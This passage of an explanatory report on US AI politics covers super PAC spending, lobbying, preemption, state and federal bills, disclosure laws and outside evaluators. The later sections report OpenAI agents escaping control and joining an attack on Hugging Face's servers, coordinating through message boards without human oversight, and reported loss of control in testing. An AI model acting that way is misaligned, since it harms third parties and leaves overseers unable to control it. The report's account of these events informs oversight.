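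They then estimated how much each group's support mattered when the other groups' support stayed the same. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and about 45 percent of the time when four fifths did. Interest groups also had a substantial effect, but support among middle-income people made almost no difference.

The influence of two groups is difficult to separate when they usually want the same thing. Winship's *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes* reports a correlation of 0.78 between middle-income and affluent preferences in these data, where 1 would mean identical preferences. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that the two groups agreed more than 90 percent of the time. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, majorities of the two groups took opposite sides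 in only 185 cases. The affluent got their way in 98 of these and the middle class in 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, adds that middle-income and affluent people can differ in how much they support a policy but still agree on which policies are best. Suppose 80 percent of middle-income people want AI companies to report incidents, 60 percent want compulsory testing and 30 percent want a ban on new models, while support among the affluent is 15 points lower for each. A government that adopts only the most popular policy will choose incident reporting whichever group it follows. Enns found that policy ended up about where it would have been if the government had followed only the middle class. This is less reassuring for the middle class if the government was following the affluent, because the two groups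 may not always agree.

None of this evidence measures the influence of billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile earned roughly $146,000 in 2012, which is not enough to fund a super PAC. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), a blog exchange, Enns agrees that political influence differs between the 90th percentile and the very top, but says we can't learn about the very top from studies of the 90th percentile.

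Campaign money may also explain less of the pattern than Americans tend to assume. Researchers who applied Gilens's method to Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden found that policy favoured the affluent there too, although campaigns are cheaper and publicly subsidised.

The result on interest groups is probably more relevant to AI than the dispute over income. Well-off professionals in the seven-country survey favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people did, but a few companies have far more at stake than either group.

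### Two networks of super PACs

Two rival networks of political groups tried to shape AI policy through the 2026 midterm elections. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Leading the Future wants light federal rules and opposes rules that vary by state. It has separate committees for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

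Public First, a network that supports stricter regulation, started a few months later to counter it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, part of the network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

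News reports often describe Public First's advertisements as paid for by Anthropic, but Sledge notes that the company barred the use of its gift on elections. The restriction matters less than it may seem to, because a group that can spend Anthropic's money on research and public education has more of its other donors' money left for campaigns.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, the contests in which each party picks its candidate. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan.

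### The Bores race

Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) describes an early advertisement against him that argued such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Other advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, although one of Palantir's founders had helped fund the network that ran them.

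Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts total AI-related spending on the race at over $27 million, a figure that covers more groups than Sledge's. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Groups that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million for him, including $3.3 million from a committee funded by a cryptocurrency executive. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on June 23, with 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39 percent.

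The side that spent more than twice as much lost, though many people took the result as a victory for the AI industry. Bores had also been an underdog from the start. The retiring representative and the governor both endorsed Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

The prediction market Kalshi put Bores's chance of winning at 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and at 31 percent on the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him nationally known and bringing in donations from people who opposed them. But he may have gained support for unrelated reasons, or the attacks may have kept him from gaining more. One race isn't enough evidence to tell which of these happened.

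The industry did not clearly gain an ally in Lasher either. In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies, and he had already promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres.

### The retreat and the final results

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. UA.News, citing CNBC figures, reported about $78.5 million in spending on federal candidates by October 20, 74 percent of it in primaries.

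Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Trouble with donors was probably another reason. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

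The retreat was incomplete. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the last weeks of the campaign on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light, uniform federal rules | Stricter regulation |
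| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

NDTV Profit, the source of these totals, also reports larger spending by Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry ($166 million), and by Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI developer (more than $445 million). Both helped elect people who will vote on AI policy, though neither declared it as the purpose of the spending.

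### Why wins and losses do not measure influence

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the difference doesn't mean that its money was more effective. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance. It can expect 42 wins without changing any votes. A group that wants to change results has to back candidates who might lose, so it will have a worse record even if its money has more effect.

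Winning candidates may also disappoint the people who paid for their advertisements. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and Donalds then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails. Public First helped elect the architects of major state AI laws in Colorado and California, but both had favoured regulation long before it helped them.

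Spending can influence politicians it never targets. In 2024, Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and other candidates could see what might happen if they crossed the industry. Leading the Future seems to have wanted to make a similar example of Bores. A legislator who expects $8 million of hostile advertising has less to gain from supporting a popular AI bill, and may drop it before it becomes public. Election results would not show this effect, but researchers could look for it by checking whether legislators elsewhere withdrew or weakened AI bills after the campaign against Bores began.

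The threat of pro-AI spending can also lose its effect on lawmakers. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending.

It is uncertain how much voters had AI in mind. According to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, 56 percent of respondents in one poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration enforcement. Local ballots on data centres are clearer evidence because voters decide one question at a time. In 44 of the 45 with complete counts, voters chose new restrictions or rejected new projects. But these votes weren't about testing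 or incident reporting, and someone who dislikes a noisy data centre nearby may have no opinion on either.

### What lobbying figures can show

Lobbying is harder for voters to see than advertising, and it continues between elections. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record. Fortune (2026) reported that six large technology and AI companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

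*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The exact total is doubtful, because the amounts listed in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) add up to only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Meta, the owner of Facebook, spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

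These sums are small for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which investors value at close to $1 trillion each. But low spending doesn't imply low influence. If lobbying works mainly by helping legislators who already agree with the lobbyists, as Hall and Deardorff argue, a few knowledgeable people with a draft amendment may achieve a lot.

The totals also combine spending by groups with opposing aims. Public First outspent Leading the Future in the election campaigns, and some companies lobby for more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, was therefore wrong about the campaigns and oversimplified the lobbying when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company raised, such as export controls for chips (Anthropic) and cybersecurity tests (OpenAI), but the subject alone doesn't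 show what the company asked for.

### The fight over preemption

The industry's clearest goal has been federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes how the Senate version used broadband funding to enforce the ban. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in new funding, and those that accepted some of it and then regulated AI could lose their share of $42.5 billion.

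Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the ban, and a late offer to shorten it to five years failed to save it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, which suggests that the industry cannot always buy the law it wants. But Republican lawmakers were trying again by November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without a new law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, with Colorado's AI Act as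 an example. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. By the end of November, no court had ruled on the commission's theory.

Meanwhile, state lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to an industry count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bills below are among the most prominent.

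| State | Bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047, safety duties for developers of the largest models | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California | SB 53, safety disclosures and incident reports | The governor signed it in 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act, safety disclosures and incident reports | The governor signed it in December 2025 |
| Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | The state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law based on giving notice |
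| Connecticut | SB 5, a broad AI law | The governor signed it in 2026, despite an industry request for a veto |
| Utah | Safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | The sponsor withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back |

Colorado is the best example here of a state retreating after pressure. It rewrote its AI law after Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, but before any court ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Legislators may also have decided that the original was unworkable, and the sequence of events can't show which reason mattered more.

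The number of bills also overstates how much states are regulating. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) identified 3,124 state AI bills and sorted them using a language model, with checks by people. About 62 percent would regulate AI, but one in four would only create a task force or require a study or report. A legislator who supports a study can claim to have acted on AI without imposing a burden on anyone. A study may also be a sensible first step for a legislature that knows little about AI.

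### The proposals before Congress

By October 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current two-year session, according to POGO. Some deal with a single danger. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut down their systems and a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

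*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals to regulate frontier AI as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Its Republican co-author has not joined the revised version |
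| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | A Democratic senator has introduced it |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act shows how far the debate over preemption moved in a few months. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal rules would have overridden the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's November revision would make federal law a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force.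 None of the three proposals now preempts stronger state laws.

This shift came after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so the election probably contributed to it. The shift still doesn't make any of the bills likely to pass. The old Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce whatever it hasn't passed. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, a long time in such a fast-changing field.

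In the meantime, companies operate under promises they helped write. On September 29, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A state can't fine a company for breaking such a moral commitment, though the company may lose goodwill.

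### How early agreement between the parties narrowed

American politicians once agreed on AI more than on most subjects. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with four case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. In those years, both parties widely supported AI legislation, including some fairly controversial kinds of regulation.

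Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. None of these was fixed for AI early on, so a bill's supporters could place the issue in whichever policy area offered the least resistance, which the researchers call subsystem shopping. For example, a legislator worried about unfair algorithms might present a bill as insurance regulation instead of a racial justice measure, and call an academic to testify instead of an activist.

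Agreement on AI legislation became harder as the issue grew. AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, lobbying became better coordinated, and legislators who had agreed on mild measures began to argue about stronger ones. Lobbying is only part of the explanation, because two parties can easily agree to study AI and then disagree about whether to fine a company, even if nobody lobbies them.

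The evidence for the early agreement is stronger than the evidence for why it narrowed. The survey and the case studies end in 2022, before most of the change. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies covered only bills that passed, which are more likely than failed ones to have had support from both parties.

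Later events also don't fit a steady rise in partisanship. In 2025, nearly every senator voted to protect state AI laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Politicians from both parties apparently still see a reason to act, but they find it harder to agree on a particular rule.

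### Asking the public for comments

Governments can also invite anyone to comment on a proposed policy, which in principle gives a citizen the same chance to be heard as a company, but few citizens comment. Aaronson and Moreno examined consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which attracted 510, 326 and 73 comments respectively. The American figure is about one comment per million people. Aaronson and Moreno also found little sign that the governments had used the comments. Officials may have learned from comments they never mentioned, but a citizen who gets no answer can't know this and has little reason to write again.

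A consultation with so few comments is easy to flood. In 2019, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write 1,001 of the 1,810 comments the government received on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme. When Weiss asked people to tell these comments from human ones, their guesses were no better than chance. He told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments, which a real campaign would not do.

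Larger cases have involved false identities as well as automated text. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet regulation were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted millions of them in the names of real people without their consent. A college student on the other side of the issue submitted 7.7 million using software that invented names. In 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed limits on gas appliances. They came through a platform that advertised its use of AI. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to the regulator.

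The damage from fake comments depends on how officials use them. Agencies are supposed to weigh reasons and evidence, not count supporters, so a thousand invented letters that repeat one argument should carry no more weight than a single letter. But someone has to read them all, and a useful comment may get lost among the rest. An elected board may also count letters informally to gauge how angry voters are. Checking identities would reduce fraud, but it could discourage people who fear their employer from commenting, including staff at AI companies who know about safety problems.

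### Other reasons for slow lawmaking

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, although most voters want stricter rules. Congress also fails to pass laws that nobody powerful opposes, so its inaction on AI doesn't prove that companies have captured it.

Part of the explanation is procedural. Saxena reports that at a broadband industry conference in September, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The package that he and Trahan drafted in June 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so they split it up. One committee approved 11 of the resulting bills in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Committees also protect their jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues describe reports that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over some of their work.

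The election did little to remove these obstacles. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government will probably leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes and two thirds of the House. Opponents of regulation therefore need to persuade far fewer people than supporters do, so a modest amount of lobbying is more effective at blocking a law than at passing one.

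Gridlock in Congress can also hurt the industry. Companies that want federal law to preempt state AI laws need Congress to act, and until it does, states can keep passing their own.

People who want more oversight of AI also disagree about who should provide it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of the Utah bill, wanted states to keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud while the federal government handled catastrophic risks. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, complained that some laws make companies check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. Schruers represents companies that would save money under a single standard, but a small business with customers in 50 states would have the same problem.

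Some caution is also reasonable. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and because AI changes quickly, a hasty definition of a "frontier model" could soon cover the wrong systems. But the pace of change is also an argument against waiting, or against fixing any rule for long. Fiefia objected to a proposal to block state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

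Capture, gridlock, disagreement and caution should each cause different bills to fail. According to Representative Sam Liccardo, both the large AI developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If company opposition is the main obstacle, Congress should pass a bill limited to those measures fairly quickly but get stuck on licensing and liability. If even the limited bill fails in the new Congress, gridlock would be the more likely explanation. But a company can support audits in public while its lobbyists ask for changes that make the audits useless, so this test also requires comparing the bill's final text with its first draft.

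## What governments learn from AI companies and experts

To write any of these bills well or enforce one, officials need to know what AI models can do and what has already gone wrong with them. A few companies hold most of that knowledge. Governments can test models themselves, require companies to report what they know, hear from employees, or rely on outside evaluators given access by a company. OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in 2026 tested most of these channels.

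### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law aims to produce better evidence on AI's risks to inform future rules.

According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within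 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

The law lets companies decide how good their plans are. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can comply with a plan that has little substance, but it faces a fine if it lies about following the plan, which makes its statements more credible.

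The first big test of the incident-reporting rule was the July attack on Hugging Face's servers, which led to no report under the rule. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, a Mission Local article, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. On August 10, a state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

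LawAI, a legal research group, explains why. Three of the law's four categories of incident require physical injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI doubts that the attack met all of these conditions. California learned the details from OpenAI's announcement and a group of outside investigators.

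OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that after the attack, the company asked California to strengthen the law. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a stronger law would also bind its competitors.

Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little about it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that incident reports are exempt from public-records laws and that the Office of Emergency Services gives the governor and legislature only an anonymised yearly summary. The office must also leave out trade secrets. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed summary could easily reveal which company it was about, which gives the office a reason to keep it vague.

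California's legislature changed the bill considerably before passing it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened it. An earlier version required yearly outside audits, but the final law does not. Not every change helped the companies, since the final law also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths to more than 50.

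New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. A shorter deadline helps only if the definition of an incident covers what officials need to hear about.

The European Union can do more without waiting for a company to report. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. However, the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved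 in the attack, so the exemption might have covered part of what happened.

### Government testing institutes

Officials depend less on company reports if they can test models themselves. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. In 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test major models before and after release.

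Government testers can learn things a company might not publicise. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its staff can also work with officials who have secret knowledge about weapons, knowledge that a company's own testers may lack.

But both institutes began without legal power to demand access to models. An institute that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company, even if nobody asks it to. Testing a finished model also wouldn't have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from experimental models during the company's internal work.

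### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell the state what a company leaves out of its reports. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* points out that California will need whistleblowers to find out whether companies are complying with the law.

SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the definition of who is covered. The engineers who noticed odd network traffic at OpenAI in May might not have qualified. Older California laws protect all employees who report illegal conduct, but a strange event may not be illegal, and an engineer may not know whether it is.

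Formal protection may also do little to reassure people who have seen colleagues lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to the commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, their former colleagues now have a reason to say less to outsiders.

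### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began in October with six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

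Anthropic compares METR's presence at the company to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. An important difference is that a bank examiner works for the government and the bank can't choose a different one, while Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

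OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations in November.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's removal of confidential information |
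| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Its findings, except results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | General lessons, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

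Apollo's rule on conversations restricts what it can publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence before it can publish the claim. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from false rumours, but it may leave readers knowing that information is missing without knowing what it is.

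In an earlier, more restrictive pilot at OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, gave the company a 61-page report but gave the public only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. A company may have good reasons to hide a security flaw from the public, but those reasons rarely apply to a regulator. A law could therefore require evaluators to send regulators the full version.

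Evaluators also need enough time. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

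Evaluators who depend on a company's permission still sometimes contradict it. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR was judging the argument, so its conclusion doesn't mean the risk was high. It published the review in May, when it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

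The information that companies withhold isn't always important either. METR (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from another risk report and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for the company without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

### Deceit, selective emphasis and honest error

A company that gives officials a false picture may be lying, choosing true facts that mislead, or mistaken itself. Officials need to know which, because penalties for lying don't help a company understand its own systems.

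Much of the delay in reporting the Hugging Face attack looks like an honest mistake, since OpenAI's engineers did not understand the traffic they saw in May. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. A company can't report an attack it doesn't know it is carrying out, although it can be at fault for not monitoring its systems closely enough.

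OpenAI's first account in July was also incomplete. In August, its staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement, as Fortune (2026) reports. The company may still have been investigating in July, or may have preferred to give a shorter account.

An earlier case is closer to selective emphasis. OpenAI ran some safety tests for o1 on nearly finished versions of the model rather than the one it released. In NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice’*, the company's head of safety systems says the later changes were too small to matter, but acknowledges OpenAI missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly. Even if all the test results were correct, they could have misled readers about which version the company had tested.

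On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about safety. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring those signs would be very different from missing them, and no court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had been transparent and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

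The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If the claim about the subpoenas is true, even an official with legal power to demand documents can struggle to get them, and an agency that can only request them would probably get less.

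Accurate disclosures can also be hard to use. Companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that outsiders can clearly interpret only the results of standard question-and-answer tests. These tests made up about 80 percent of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 40 percent of Anthropic's, so Google DeepMind's results were the easiest to interpret. But answering written questions is very different from working in a laboratory. Officials may have to choose between results they can understand and results that better reflect the real danger.

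### Who employs and funds the experts

Officials who don't trust a company's account can ask an independent expert, if they can find one. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) observe that officials tend to rely on people who have developed or invested in AI, many of whom have ties to the largest AI suppliers. Public consultations don't necessarily correct this. In Colombia's consultation on AI, 42 of the 73 respondents came from universities, 18 came from the private sector, and only one was classed as an individual.

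Industry also employs a growing share of the people who understand AI. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Many of those who stay in universities have received company money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) looked at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding could be traced had received some.

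Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence AI rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. These are expert opinions, so they can't show how often companies use these methods or how much the methods change the law.

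Funding alone doesn't prove that an expert is biased. The evidence on how funding affects research is better in medicine, where researchers can compare company-funded drug studies with others. A 2017 Cochrane review found that the company-funded studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for research on AI policy.

Industry's critics have such ties too. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on how to carry out SB 53, has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the state office that receives the incident reports. Two work for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. Few people have the right knowledge, so excluding everyone with a connection might leave officials with hardly anyone to ask. Requiring experts to disclose their funding and employment would at least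 let officials compare advice from people with different interests.

### Forecasts as a test of expertise

Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, so they let people judge experts without guessing at their motives. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scored 18 months of predictions.

The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events in general) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard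 mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

Governments should take the leaders of AI companies seriously when they predict what AI will soon be able to do. Those leaders see new models months before anyone else, and officials who dismissed all their predictions as marketing would have been badly unprepared.

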